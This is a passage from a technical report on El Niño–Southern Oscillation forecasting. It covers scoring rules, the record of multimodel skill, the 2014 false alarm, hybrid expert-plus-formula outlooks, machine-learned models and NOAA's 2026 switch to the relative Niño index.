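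| 2 / 8 / 90 | La Niña | 1.77 | 0.556 | −2.81 |

If La Niña occurs, the bold forecaster's RPS skill for that one forecast is 1 − 1.77/0.556 = −2.19. If the Pacific stays neutral, the skill is −2.65, which looks worse even though the forecast was less wrong. The baseline has a small RPS on neutral outcomes, so dividing by it exaggerates the forecaster's error. The formula therefore averages the scores across forecasts before dividing.

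Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose the chances really are 10/30/60. A forecaster who publishes those numbers has an expected RPS of 0.33 and an expected log gain of +0.20. One who believes them but publishes 2/8/90 to look decisive has an expected RPS of 0.43 and an expected log gain of −0.11. The exaggerated forecast is still slightly better than the baseline on RPS (0.43 against 0.46), but worse than the baseline on the log score.

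The scores also treat near misses differently. If El Niño occurs, forecasts of 10/30/60 and 30/10/60 get the same log score, because both gave El Niño 60%. The ranked score is better for 10/30/60 (0.17 against 0.25, where lower is better), because that forecast put more of the remaining probability on neutral, the category next to El Niño.

Tippett and colleagues explain the log score with a bet. A gambler spreads all their money over the categories in proportion to the forecast probabilities, at odds set by the baseline. Each result multiplies their money by $p/q$. For the 10/30/60 forecast, the multiplier is 1.8 if El Niño comes and 0.3 if La Niña does. The log score is the logarithm of that multiplier. Over many rounds, the honest forecaster's money would typically grow by about 22% a round, and the exaggerator's would shrink by about 11%.

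A forecast that gives 0% to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity. To prevent this, Tippett and colleagues add a little to each category when they turn an ensemble into probabilities. If $n$ of $N$ runs fall in one of $C$ categories, that category's probability is $(n + 1/C)/(N+1)$. With three categories and 99 runs, none showing La Niña, La Niña still gets a third of one percent. Scoring published outlooks that round small chances down to zero would require their unrounded figures.

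Giving each state a baseline probability of one third is a simplification. Neutral conditions occur about 20% of the time in winter and nearly 60% in spring, so a 60% forecast of neutral conditions gives users a lot of information in January but almost none in April.

The choice of score can also affect what forecasters decide to publish. Tippett and colleagues divided El Niño and La Niña by strength, giving five or seven categories instead of the usual three, and scored forecasts for 1982–2015, most of them hindcasts. The ranked skill score hardly changed, but the log skill score of the combined models rose for the seasons and lead times least affected by the spring barrier. The models' forecasts therefore contained information about strength that three categories leave out.

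### The first nine years

The American Meteorological Society paper covers forecasts from February 2002 to January 2011 by the 20 models (12 dynamical and 8 statistical) whose seasonal pattern the previous section described. Six months ahead (counting from the last data to the start of the season), individual models' correlations ranged from 0.1 to about 0.7 over the whole year. They ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 for winter seasons and from below zero to 0.55 for summer.

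These results were slightly worse than the correlations of about 0.6 that researchers had reported in the 1990s with cruder models. At six months, the average correlation in the paper was 0.65 in hindcasts for 1981–2010 and 0.42 for 2002–11. At three months, the figures were 0.75 and 0.61.

Barnston and his colleagues attributed most of the gap to the period, which had no very strong event. The index also varied less than usual, especially in April–June, when its standard deviation was 0.31 °C, compared with 0.59 °C over three decades. Low variability reduces the correlation, as it does every spring. When they moved a nine-year window through the hindcasts, average skill closely followed the variability of the index (a correlation of about 0.8), and the early 1990s were also hard to predict. After allowing for this, they judged that the models had improved slightly since the 1990s, but the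 improvement was not statistically significant.

A later comparison by Barnston and colleagues suggests that the explanation is incomplete. They compared the real-time plume with the eight newer North American models, whose forecasts for those years were nearly all hindcasts. The figures are average correlations of individual models, and lead time here is measured to the middle of the season.

| Lead time | Newer models, 1982–2010 | Newer models, 2002–11 | Real-time plume (12 dynamical models), 2002–11 |
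|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 4.5 months | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 7.5 months | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

The newer models did as well in 2002–11 as over the whole period, so those years were not unusually hard for them. Better modeling probably explains some of the difference in skill between them and the plume. But their developers also knew what had happened in 2002–10 while building them, whereas the plume forecasts were made before the events. Barnston and colleagues acknowledge that hindcasting gives the newer models an advantage, but call it slight. These figures don't show how large it was, and the newer models might well have scored below their hindcast figure of 0.73 in real time.

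The real-time record also showed a systematic fault that the 2012 paper calls slippage. Many models' forecasts best matched observations from one or more months before the season they were meant for. The models started new events too late and too weakly and kept old ones going too long. Slippage grew with lead time and was milder in the hindcasts. IRI's *How Good Have ENSO Forecasts Been Lately?* found the same lag of several months in the dynamical forecasts for 2012–14. The models often did not predict a change until it had begun to appear in the observations.

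Tippett, Barnston and Li (2012), in *Performance of Recent Multimodel ENSO Forecasts*, checked whether the width of the forecast plume was a good guide to uncertainty. On average it was, because the models disagreed more at the lead times and in the seasons with larger errors. But the spread was too narrow for the actual errors, particularly among the statistical models, and an unusually wide plume in a given year gave users little extra information. Kirtman and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about agreement between successive forecasts.

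### Dynamical against statistical models

Through the 1990s, nobody had shown that dynamical models were better than statistical ones. Barnston and colleagues found a difference in 2012, although such differences are hard to detect in nine years of forecasts. For each of 108 combinations of season and lead time, they ranked the 20 models by correlation and tested whether the dynamical ones ranked higher. By chance, five or six combinations should have passed the usual 5% threshold, and 20 did. They also shuffled the labels "dynamical" and "statistical" among the models 5,000 times. Only about 3% of the shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one.

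The shuffling treats the models as the sample and the nine years as fixed. It therefore supports the claim that dynamical models did better in 2002–11, which is weaker than the claim that they will do better in the next decade.

The dynamical models' advantage came almost entirely from forecasts that started around April and May. Barnston's team suggested that dynamical models can use changes in the ocean within the latest month, while most statistical models work from monthly or seasonal averages. Statistical models also need a long record to fit, and subsurface measurements across much of the Pacific began only in the 1990s. Funding may have mattered too, because funders had favoured dynamical research for two decades. Several of the statistical models had hardly changed since the 1980s or 1990s, and a modern one might have done better.

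A December 2024 study by Azhar Ehsan and colleagues, summarised in US CLIVAR's *When Models Miss the Mark*, more than doubled the record of scored forecasts. The team compared the average of the dynamical models with the average of the statistical ones across 253 real-time forecasts, one for each month from February 2002.

The results depended on the starting month:

- For forecasts from February to May, the dynamical average was clearly better. The statistical average lost skill quickly, and its correlation was only about 0.75 even for the first season after an April or May start.
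- From June to August, the statistical average was slightly ahead, by a small margin.
- In the remaining months there was little to choose between them. Forecasts from October to December did well for about five seasons and then fell away as they reached the following spring, to 0.3 or lower for the statistical models.

Ehsan's team found a correlation of 0.91 between the errors of the two averages. Physical simulations of the ocean and regressions on past data mostly failed together, despite their different methods. This is partly because both start from similar observations, and probably partly because events such as wind bursts, which neither can predict, push the Pacific away from both forecasts at once. If two forecasts have errors of equal size with a correlation of 0.91, averaging them reduces the typical error by only about 2%. Agreement between the two kinds of model is therefore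 weak evidence that either is right.

### The start of an event

Ehsan's team also measured how often the models predicted the start of an event, which is what most users want to know. They counted a hit if the forecast for the season in which the event began reached the half-degree threshold. The average of the dynamical models caught the start of about 60% or more of El Niños up to three seasons ahead, and 30–40% at longer lead times. For La Niña, it caught 40–60% up to two seasons ahead, then about 20%, and soon none. The average of the statistical models did worse on El Niño and almost never caught the start of a La Niña. Its only La Niña successes came at two long lead times, and *How good have models been at predicting ENSO in the 21st century?* attributes them to chance.

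The percentages are imprecise because the period had only seven El Niños and seven La Niñas. A 60% success rate is about four events out of seven, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 90%. With seven events on each side, even a gap of four hits against one would not be statistically significant. The difference between El Niño and La Niña is plausible, since it appears at many lead times and in the size of the errors, but nobody has explained it.

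Onsets are harder to predict than the course of an event already under way, for which persistence is often a strong forecast. In the 2012 scoring, the models clearly beat persistence for winter seasons only when forecasting six months or more ahead. For summer seasons, persistence was the worst forecast of all at leads of one month or more. To predict an onset, a model has to forecast a change that the latest index values don't yet show. Because events tend to begin between April and June, most such forecasts also have to cross the spring barrier.

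Ehsan's team counted hits in a way that makes onsets look even harder to forecast. To minimise squared error, a forecaster should shrink predictions toward the average when skill is low, as the formula for the mean squared error skill score implies. The June–August index has a standard deviation of 0.74 °C, so it passes +0.5 °C about 25% of the time, assuming a normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, the best single-value forecast has a standard deviation of 0.37 °C and passes +0.5 °C about 9% of the time. It would miss most El Niños even if it were as good as the available information allows. This probably affects the statistical models most, because their makers fit them by minimising squared error.

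Counting hits also ignores false alarms, so a forecaster who announced an El Niño every month would catch every onset. Probability forecasts avoid both problems. A 35% forecast of El Niño before an onset earns credit under a proper score if the usual frequency was lower.

### Comparing two forecasters when events are few

When two models forecast the same ocean over the same 200 months, they tend to miss the same events. If one has a slightly higher correlation, the standard tests for that difference wrongly assume that the two scores come from independent samples.

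DelSole and Tippett (2016), in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, proposed a simpler test. For each month, see which forecast was closer to the observed index. Take a step up if it was model A and a step down if it was model B. If the models are equally good and the months are independent, the path is a random walk, like a record of coin tosses. After $N$ months, with $K$ wins for A, the position is

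$$d_N = 2K - N$$

and it should lie between about $-2\sqrt{N}$ and $+2\sqrt{N}$ in 95% of cases. After 100 months the limits are ±20, so a model needs about 60 wins to 40. With small samples the demands are steeper. Out of 20 comparisons a model has to win 15, and out of nine it has to win eight.

The test doesn't require assumptions about how the errors are distributed, and it works with any rule for judging which of two forecasts was better. It can also compare an average of several models with one of its own members. Because it doesn't account for the size of the errors, a model that is slightly better in most months and much worse in the rest can still be rated higher.

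A chart of the walk also shows when something changed. CFSv2, one of the US weather service's models, had a break in its starting data around 1999, when new satellite measurements came in. DelSole and Tippett corrected each model for its average error in 1982–98 and ran the comparison from 1999. Within a few years CFSv2 fell outside the limits against every other model. When they started the walk in 1982 instead, the slope changed visibly around 2000, so someone who knew nothing about the satellites could have spotted the problem.

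The comparison also included a baseline even simpler than ENSO-CLIPER. For each calendar month and lead time, it uses a straight line to predict the future index from the previous month's index alone. When fitted to 1982–98 and tested on 1999–2014, it was closer to the outcome significantly more often than every dynamical model except two from Canada, and more often than the average of the models. In a shorter test on 2011–14, with the corrections recalculated from 1999–2010, it beat only one model and was level with the others.

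This result comes from a different measurement than the finding that dynamical models are better, which it seems to contradict. The 2012 comparison used correlation, which doesn't penalize a model for running too warm. DelSole and Tippett counted how often each forecast was closer, so a model with a warm bias won less often. They also pooled all months of the year, so any advantage the dynamical models had in spring was mixed with months where they had none. Risbey and colleagues used the same kind of walk and found that the way the analyst corrects for bias can also change the models' ranking.

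The random walk test does not solve the problem of overlapping forecasts. Forecast errors in neighbouring months are similar, so one model can win many months in a row because of a single event. DelSole and Tippett tried skipping months and adjusting the statistics, but errors were still correlated after a year, and the conclusions depended on the adjustment. They decided to run the test unadjusted and state that it tests whether the wins look like independent coin tosses. They argue that the result is still useful if the wins don't look independent, because it is reasonable to favour a model that has been winning lately.

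That is fair as advice on which model to use next month, but it overstates the evidence about which model is better in general. For sixteen years of monthly forecasts, the significance limits are about ±28 steps. If the same model came closer every month for three years, the walk would move 36 steps, and the difference would count as significant even if the models tied over the other thirteen years. To allow for this, an analyst can count each El Niño or La Niña once. That leaves 14 comparisons over the 2002–23 record, and a model would have to come closer in 12 of them for the difference to be significant.

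## Combining models with expert judgement, 2014 to 2019

Models produce index values, but forecasters study those values and choose the probabilities in the outlook that farmers and water managers read. In 2014 forecasters gave El Niño an 80% chance, and it didn't arrive when they expected. Forecasters at the Climate Prediction Center later tested which parts of the job people did well and which they should leave to a formula.

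### The El Niño that stalled in 2014

Between January and April 2014, a series of westerly wind bursts sent warm water eastward below the surface of the Pacific. The heat stored there in March was the highest for that month since 1979, and many people compared the situation with early 1997. In March, the Center and IRI, which issued the outlook jointly at the time, announced an El Niño Watch and put the chance of El Niño at 50%. On 8 May they raised it to about 80% for late autumn and early winter. In *El Niño or Bust*, L'Heureux (2014) declined to predict the strength of the event and put the chance that no El Niño would form at roughly 2 in 10. She recalled that in 2012 the forecast chance had reached 75% and no El Niño had formed.

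The surface of the tropical Pacific warmed in May 2014, but winds and rainfall over most of the region stayed near average, and the heat stored below the surface had been decreasing for two months. In its June discussion, the Climate Prediction Center reported that the models had become slightly less favourable to El Niño but its forecasters were just as confident as before. They put the chance of El Niño at 70% for the summer and 80% for the autumn and winter. Individual runs of the US weather service's model ranged from no warming to slightly above 2 °C, according to *Details on the June 2014 ENSO discussion* (2014).

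The index then fell back to near zero in July and August and recovered slowly in the autumn. A journalist who had predicted a "super El Niño" in the spring retracted the prediction in Slate's *El Niño Is Sputtering. Why I (and Almost Everyone Else) Was Wrong* (2014). The Climate Prediction Center declared a weak El Niño on 5 March 2015. L'Heureux, who had worked on the outlook since 2007, told State of the Planet (2019) that the team had declared an event that late in the cycle only once more, in early 2019.

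The 2014 El Niño forecasts, usually called a false alarm, were right about winter and wrong about summer when scored on the index alone, which is what the percentages in the monthly table refer to. *Were Model Predictions of El Niño a Big Bust?*, the forecasters' own review, notes that the index passed +0.5 °C for several overlapping seasons in late 2014 and early 2015. The Center withheld the declaration because the atmosphere had not clearly responded.

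IRI's *2014 July Quick Look* (2014) includes the official probabilities and a second set that IRI computed from the models. For the second set, IRI centred a bell curve on the plain average of all the models and set its width from their expected skill for that season and lead time. The log gains below are this report's calculation, using the long-run frequencies as the baseline.

| | Jul–Sep 2014 | Nov 2014–Jan 2015 |
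|---|---|---|
| Official chance of El Niño (10 July) | 68% | 78% |
| IRI's model-based chance (17 July) | 51% | 75% |
| Long-run frequency of El Niño | 27% | 36% |
| Outcome on the index | neutral | El Niño |
| Log gain, official | −0.39 | +0.77 |
| Log gain, model-based | +0.06 | +0.73 |

The forecasters were mainly wrong about timing. They expected the event to start in the summer and trusted that expectation more than the models justified. IRI computed its figures a week later, with slightly newer data. Two seasons from one event are also too few to show which method is better.

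In February 2015, the official table on IRI's site put the chance of El Niño in September–November at 39%, barely above the long-run rate of 34%. By that autumn, one of the strongest El Niños on record was under way. The forecast was reasonable, because forecasts made in February have to cross the spring barrier, but it gave users almost no warning.

### Why the warming stalled

Researchers have proposed several causes for the stall in 2014, and most involve the winds. The westerly bursts stopped in May and June, and a strong burst of easterly wind followed in the summer. The western Pacific's surface was also warm, which left too little temperature contrast with the east to weaken the trade winds. Farther away, a cold patch in the southeast Pacific and an unusually warm Indian Ocean may have encouraged easterly winds along the equator.

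Researchers later looked for these causes in model runs. In the May 2014 runs of two forecasting systems, those that stayed neutral had mostly kept the cold patch in the southeast Pacific, while those that developed an El Niño had lost it. The same runs did not support the idea that warm water in the west had kept El Niño from developing. In another model, imposing the observed Indian Ocean temperatures made El Niño less likely but did not rule it out. The causes could have acted together, and one event can't show how much each contributed.

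The easterly burst may also have contributed to the 2015-2016 El Niño. Levine and McPhaden argue in *How the July 2014 easterly wind burst gave the 2015-2016 El Niño…* that the burst stopped the warming in 2014 and kept heat in the equatorial Pacific that would normally have drained away.

In their review, the forecasters defend the models by arguing that the observed index stayed inside the range of the models' predictions throughout 2014. The average prediction for most of the year was a weak El Niño, and very few models ever predicted a strong one. Readers objected in the comments that a range this wide could never be wrong. The forecasters concede part of this in a footnote, noting that adding models widens the range and makes the test easier to pass. In April, only one model was low enough to keep the outcome inside the range. A proper score handles the objection better, because a forecaster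 who spreads probability widely gives less of it to whatever happens.

### How forecasters made the official outlook

From 2014 to 2019, each member of the team filled in the whole monthly table of 27 probabilities, and the official outlook was the average of their answers. *Strength Outlooks for the El Niño–Southern Oscillation* (L'Heureux, Tippett and colleagues, 2019) compares the forecasters to jurors, who hear several lines of evidence and have to reach the most defensible judgement. The team did not commit to one set of models, because the best available set keeps changing.

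During the strong El Niño of 2015–16, users wanted to know how strong the event would be, as well as whether it would occur. With nine categories of strength, each forecaster would have had to supply 81 probabilities a month. Tom Di Liberto, a member of the forecast team, wrote in *ENSO forecast mash-ups* that the forecasters would mutiny.

In principle the three published probabilities already contain a forecast of strength. If the forecaster's beliefs about the index follow a bell curve, only one curve matches a given set of three probabilities. Let $P_a$ be the chance of El Niño (above $x_a$ = +0.5 °C) and $P_b$ the chance of La Niña (below $x_b$ = −0.5 °C). The curve's standard deviation and mean are

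$$\sigma = \frac{x_a - x_b}{\Phi^{-1}(1-P_a) - \Phi^{-1}(P_b)}, \qquad \mu = x_a - \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-P_a)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The July 2014 outlook for November–January gave La Niña 2%, neutral 20% and El Niño 78%. These figures imply a mean of 1.1 °C, a standard deviation of 0.78 °C, and a 12.5% chance that the index would exceed 2 °C.

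If the forecasters had moved one percentage point from La Niña to neutral, the standard deviation would have fallen to 0.64 °C and the chance of passing 2 °C to 6%. Nobody can judge a remote possibility to within one percentage point, so the implied forecast of strength is unreliable. The problem is worse near certainty. L'Heureux and colleagues show that a 99.9% chance of El Niño can imply an expected index of 2.9 °C, and a 99.99% chance one of 3.8 °C.

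### Averaging and correcting the models

An alternative is to take the probabilities from the models. The main source was the North American Multi-Model Ensemble, the set of eight dynamical models that Barnston and colleagues had scored. Its hindcasts contain about 100 runs for each starting month, and the average weights each run equally.

Before averaging the models' predictions, forecasters correct each model for its systematic error. They calculate its average prediction for a given target month and lead time over 1982–2010 and subtract that from the new prediction. Suppose a model's July runs have on average predicted 27.0 °C for December, while the observed average is 26.6 °C. If this July's run predicts 28.2 °C, forecasters read it as 1.2 °C above normal, not 1.6 °C, because the model's predictions are usually 0.4 °C too warm. For CFSv2, which has a break around 1999, and one other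 model, L'Heureux and colleagues used only 1999–2010.

A correction based on past years works only while the bias stays the same. When IRI reviewed the forecasts for 2012–14, it found that the average of the dynamical models had been too warm. At a lead time of four months, this average followed the rises and falls of the index better than the statistical average did (a correlation of 0.60 against 0.46), but its typical error was larger (0.32 °C against 0.29 °C).

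Averaging works because some of the models' errors cancel. If $N$ models each have a typical error $e$, and the errors of any two have a correlation $c$, the typical error of the average is

$$e\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{N}}$$

With eight models and $c$ = 0.5, an invented value, the error falls by 25%. Adding more models of the same kind could bring the total reduction to at most 29%, because the shared part of the error never cancels.

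### The hybrid method

L'Heureux and colleagues proposed dividing the work. Each forecaster gives only an expected value of the index for each season, and a formula supplies the uncertainty. They average the forecasters' values, centre a bell curve on the result, and set its standard deviation to

$$s = s_{\text{clim}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Here $s_{\text{clim}}$ is the index's usual standard deviation for that time of year, and $r$ is the correlation between past forecasts and outcomes for the same starting month and lead time. A forecast with correlation $r$ explains a share $r^2$ of the variance and leaves $1-r^2$ unexplained. With no skill ($r = 0$), the curve is as wide as the historical distribution, and it narrows toward a single value as $r$ approaches 1.

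The width depends on the season and lead time but not on the year. This agrees with the evidence that an unusually wide spread among models in a particular year does little to predict that year's error.

Suppose the forecasters expect +1.5 °C and $s_{\text{clim}}$ is 1 °C. The table shows the results for a forecast with high past skill and one with low past skill.

| | $r$ = 0.8 | $r$ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
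| Standard deviation $s$ | 0.60 °C | 0.92 °C |
| Chance of El Niño (above +0.5 °C) | 95% | 86% |
| Chance of a very strong El Niño (above +2.0 °C) | 20% | 29% |
| Chance of La Niña (below −0.5 °C) | 0.04% | 1.5% |

When forecast skill is lower, the forecast probability of El Niño falls and that of a very strong El Niño rises, because a wider curve puts more probability in both tails. People who choose percentages by intuition could easily get this wrong.

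The formula doesn't adjust the expected value, which should also shrink toward zero when skill is low. With $r$ = 0.4, correctly shrunk predictions would have a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, and +1.5 °C would be nearly four standard deviations out. The right-hand column therefore describes a forecaster whose predictions are probably too extreme. L'Heureux and colleagues accept the principle but did not make this correction, partly to keep the comparison with the ensemble simple and partly because earlier work had found that the ensemble's swings were about the right size.

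### Forty-one forecasts, three methods

The Center's forecasters had been giving expected values since mid-2015 for internal testing, alongside their official probabilities. L'Heureux and colleagues could therefore compare three methods over 41 monthly forecasts from June 2015 to September 2018:

- the official outlook, with probabilities chosen by the forecasters
- the calibrated ensemble, which uses the multi-model average as the centre of the curve and the formula for its width
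- the hybrid, which uses the forecasters' expected value as the centre and the formula for its width.

The ensemble and the hybrid have the same width, so any difference between them comes from the centre. The official outlook and the hybrid both rely on the same people's view of where the index is heading, so most of their difference comes from the width.

They scored all three with the ranked probability and log skill scores, against the long-run frequencies. The two scores gave similar rankings.

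| | Official outlook | Calibrated ensemble | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | middle | lowest, mostly below zero | highest |
| Median score | generally lowest | often above the official outlook | close to the best |
| Worst scores | milder than the ensemble's | lowest | milder than the ensemble's |
| Mean relative to month-to-month variation | above the ensemble | lowest at nearly all lead times | high |

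All three methods did very well during the strong El Niño, giving it a chance close to 100%. They all scored below zero when the Pacific returned to neutral in the summer of 2016. The ensemble did worst because it had given high probabilities to a rapid start of La Niña, even at short lead times. Its forecasts for mid-2017 leaned toward El Niño, but the Pacific stayed neutral. La Niña then arrived late in the year, although the ensemble's long-lead forecasts had given it little chance.

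The forecasters avoided the worst of these errors. L'Heureux and colleagues attribute the ensemble's failures to predicting departures that were too large, since its curve was no narrower than the hybrid's. The forecasters knew to scale the models back, but the study doesn't identify what they used to do it.

### Why the forecasters were too cautious

The official probabilities were usually closer to the long-run frequencies than the other two methods' probabilities were. They came near 0% or 100% only when at least one of the other methods gave a similarly extreme probability.

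The low median score is weaker evidence of excess caution than it looks. A proper score rewards honest forecasts on average, but the median ignores the size of the worst misses. Suppose an event with a baseline of 50% really has an 80% chance. An honest forecaster who says 80% has a median log gain of 0.47 and a mean of 0.19, while an overconfident one who says 99% has a median of 0.68 and a mean of −0.24. So the ensemble's higher median than the official outlook's could come partly from overconfidence. Better evidence of excess caution is that the hybrid, built on the same forecasters' expected values, beat the official outlook on the mean as well as the median.

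L'Heureux and colleagues suggest that loss aversion might explain the caution. People dislike a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and a conspicuously wrong forecast is a painful loss for a forecaster. L'Heureux and colleagues also note that the team usually sees model output as averages, which makes the uncertainty hard to judge.

A third explanation, which the study did not test, is that averaging the forecasters' probabilities widens the final curve. Suppose each forecaster's curve has a standard deviation of 0.6 °C, and the centres of their curves differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. Averaging their probabilities produces a curve with a standard deviation of √(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.72 °C. If the average centre is +1.0 °C, the chance of El Niño is about 76%, which is more cautious than the 80% a typical member of the team would have given. The hybrid avoids this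 by averaging the expected values first and applying the width once.

The forecasters' confidence in the summer of 2014 doesn't fit the pattern, and the hybrid can't be scored for that year because nobody collected expected values then. When L'Heureux and colleagues extended the comparison of the official outlook and the ensemble back to January 2012, the results were generally similar, except that the official outlook had higher medians than the ensemble at lead times of four months or more.

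### Nine categories of strength

The hybrid and the ensemble can give the chance of any index value, so L'Heureux and colleagues also scored them on nine categories, with boundaries every half degree from −2.0 to +2.0 °C. The hybrid's ranked skill score hardly changed, but its log score rose slightly at short lead times, which means the forecasts contained information about strength.

The team had one bad miss. In early October 2015 it did not expect the August–October average to exceed 2.0 °C, but the average did. Two of the three months were already over, so $r$ was nearly 1 and the formula gave a very narrow curve. If $r$ is 0.99, for example, $s$ is only 14% of its usual size, and a small error in the centre is enough to put the outcome in a category with almost no probability.

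### How far to trust the comparison

The 41 forecasts cover one El Niño and two La Niñas, with neutral spells between them. The ensemble's poor average came largely from two episodes, in 2016 and 2017, so the finding that people beat the models on the expected value rests on very few events. The finding about caution rests on more months, but they belong to the same three events. L'Heureux and colleagues call the record short and planned to keep tracking the methods. They include the Center's forecasters, so they were also judging their own work.

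The second weakness is the value of $r$. The hybrid applies it to people, but it came from the ensemble's hindcasts for 1982–2010, so it measures the skill of models in tests that are easier than real forecasting. At a lead time of 7.5 months, the newer models' hindcasts for 2002–11 had a correlation of 0.73, while the older models' real-time forecasts had a correlation of 0.45. If the true value were 0.45, errors would spread about 30% more widely than the formula gives with 0.73. This probably overstates the problem, because the newer models are better, but the bias is toward overconfidence.

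### Does the official outlook use the hybrid now?

The Climate Prediction Center adopted the method for forecasts of strength. It based its *ENSO Strengths* table, which gives the chances that the index will pass various thresholds, on the 2019 analysis. Di Liberto had written that the forecasters would need to supply only one number per season once the method was in regular use.

The current outlook has all nine categories. The Climate Prediction Center's *Official NOAA CPC ENSO Strength Probabilities* (2026) for July gives no formula, but the figures themselves are a clue. If they come from a single bell curve, equal steps in temperature should be equal steps in standard deviations. For February–April 2027, the July outlook gives:

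| Index | Chance of a lower value | Standard deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 °C | 3% | −1.88 |
| +1.0 °C | 22% | −0.77 |
| +1.5 °C | 64% | +0.36 |
| +2.0 °C | 93% | +1.48 |

The steps are 1.11, 1.13 and 1.12, equal to within rounding, and they imply a mean of about 1.3 °C and a standard deviation of 0.45 °C. Ten people guessing nine percentages each would be unlikely to produce such a regular curve. The Climate Prediction Center almost certainly still generates the probabilities from an expected value and a width. The fit can't show how the Center chooses the width, but the width changes with lead time as the formula requires. For November–January, the outlook issued in April implied a standard deviation of about 0.7 °C, which had narrowed to about 0.5 °C by July.

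## The 2026 El Niño, a new index and machine-learned models

Since 2019, neural networks have competed with the outlook's dynamical and statistical models. They learn from examples how one state of the ocean leads to another, without using physical equations or having a researcher choose the predictors.

### Neural networks and the short record

In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Yoo-Geun Ham and two co-authors trained a neural network to predict the Niño-3.4 index for later seasons from maps of sea surface temperature and upper-ocean heat over three consecutive months. In hindcasts for 1984–2017, the correlation between its predictions and the observed index stayed above 0.5, the usual minimum for calling a forecast skilful, up to 17 months ahead.

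Neural networks need many examples, but the observational record of the Pacific is short. Satellites have measured sea surface temperature for about 40 years, and reconstructions from ships and other point measurements add roughly a century. *A Hybrid Deep-Learning Model for El Niño Southern Oscillation* (Schloer, Newman and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that capturing the full variety of ENSO events might take 500 years of data. Ham's team therefore trained their network mostly on climate simulations and then adjusted it with observations. The network can learn the simulations' errors along with their physics, and a later group found that adjusting its own network with observations did not significantly improve it.

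Schloer and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when the training record is short. They used a single long climate simulation, which can supply as many years as a test needs. They compared a linear inverse model, in which the next state of the ocean is a fixed linear mix of the current state plus random noise, with a neural network and a hybrid, in which a network learned only to correct the linear model's errors. They trained each model on between 50 and 1,500 simulated years and tested it on 200 others, forecasting the index of a region west of Niño-3.4 twelve months ahead.

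With 50 to 100 years of training data, about as much as the real record offers, the linear model and the hybrid had correlations above 0.5, while the pure network's was below 0.4. The network needed 300 years of data to catch up. The network and the hybrid both beat the linear model only with more than 500 years. The largest swings in the simulated Pacific lie too far west, so the exact numbers may not transfer to the real one, but the ranking at short record lengths probably does.

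Sen Zhao and co-authors reached similar lead times in *Nature* in 2024 with a small set of equations. Their extended recharge oscillator tracks the surface temperature of the equatorial Pacific and the volume of warm water below it, which Cane, Zebiak and Dolan had relied on, and links both to temperature patterns in the other oceans. They fitted the equations to observations and reported skilful hindcasts up to 16–18 months ahead. The equations are few enough that a researcher can remove one ocean's influence and measure how much skill is lost, which is difficult with a neural network.

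Neither claim has been tested much in real time. On the current official index, only two El Niños have begun since Ham's paper, in 2023 and 2026, and two onsets are too few to establish a correlation at a 17-month lead. The older models' correlations fell well below their hindcast values in real-time forecasting, and the same may happen to the newer models.

### Climate-network warnings

One unconventional method, the climate-network approach, does have a real-time record. It measures how closely temperature changes in the equatorial Pacific follow those in the rest of the basin. These links tend to strengthen in the year before an El Niño, so the method raises an alarm when their average strength crosses a threshold and no El Niño is already under way. It forecasts whether an event will begin in the next calendar year.

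In *Evaluation of the Real-time El Niño Forecasts by the Climate Network Approach*, Bunde, Ludescher and Schellnhuber (2024) scored the method's twelve forecasts from 2011 to 2022. The alarms of 2013, 2017 and 2022 came before El Niños that began in 2014, 2018 and 2023, while a 2019 alarm was false. They estimated the probability of doing this well by guessing at about 0.005. In a cruder test, four alarms placed at random over the twelve years would include all three correct years in 9 of 495 arrangements, or 1.8%. That is still good evidence of some skill at a lead time where the standard models have little.

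The method's record is only weak evidence of how far to trust its next alarm. Three correct alarms out of four give a 95% interval for the success rate of 19% to 99%. Bunde and colleagues both invented the method and scored it. The forecasts are also yes or no, so a proper score can't reward the method for being more sure in one year than in another.

### Why the official index changed

The traditional index compares sea surface temperature in the Niño-3.4 region with the region's own 30-year average. For a year well in the past, the Climate Prediction Center can use the 30 years centred on it. For the current year it has only earlier decades, when the oceans were cooler, so part of the general warming shows up as El Niño and weak La Niñas can be missed. The Center's *CPC adopts Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)* (2026) gives this lag as the reason for the change to RONI, which took effect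 on 1 February 2026 according to the National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-05* (2026).

The relative index removes this warming:

$$\text{RONI} = k\,(N - T)$$

Here $N$ is the departure of the Niño-3.4 region, $T$ is the departure of the tropical oceans between 20°N and 20°S, and $k$ is a constant that gives the new index the same variance as the old one. The subtraction also makes physical sense, because rain and winds respond to how warm a patch of ocean is compared with the rest of the tropics. NOAA's *Prolonged period of above-average temperatures in the equatorial Pacific expected to peak* (2026) reports that the agency's scientists tracked both indices from 2021 and concluded that the relative one agreed better with changes in the Pacific winds.

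The Climate Prediction Center's *Cold & Warm Episodes by Season* comes in one version for each index. The same ocean, from the same temperature dataset, gets these values:

| Season | Traditional index | Relative index |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 1982–Jan 1983 | +2.2 °C | +2.5 °C |
| Nov 2015–Jan 2016 | +2.8 °C | +2.4 °C |
| Nov 2019–Jan 2020 | +0.7 °C (El Niño) | +0.2 °C (neutral) |
| Nov 2023–Jan 2024 | +2.1 °C (very strong El Niño) | +1.5 °C (strong El Niño) |
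| Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | −0.4 °C (neutral) | −1.1 °C (La Niña) |
| Mar–May 2026 | +0.5 °C (El Niño) | 0.0 °C (neutral) |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | +1.0 °C | +0.5 °C |

The choice of index changes which events count as El Niños. The traditional index shows a weak El Niño from late 2019 to early 2020, lasting the minimum five seasons for a full episode, but the relative index shows none. That event would have counted as a missed onset for the network method. The strongest event also differs, with 2015–16 highest on the traditional index and 1982–83 highest on the relative index.

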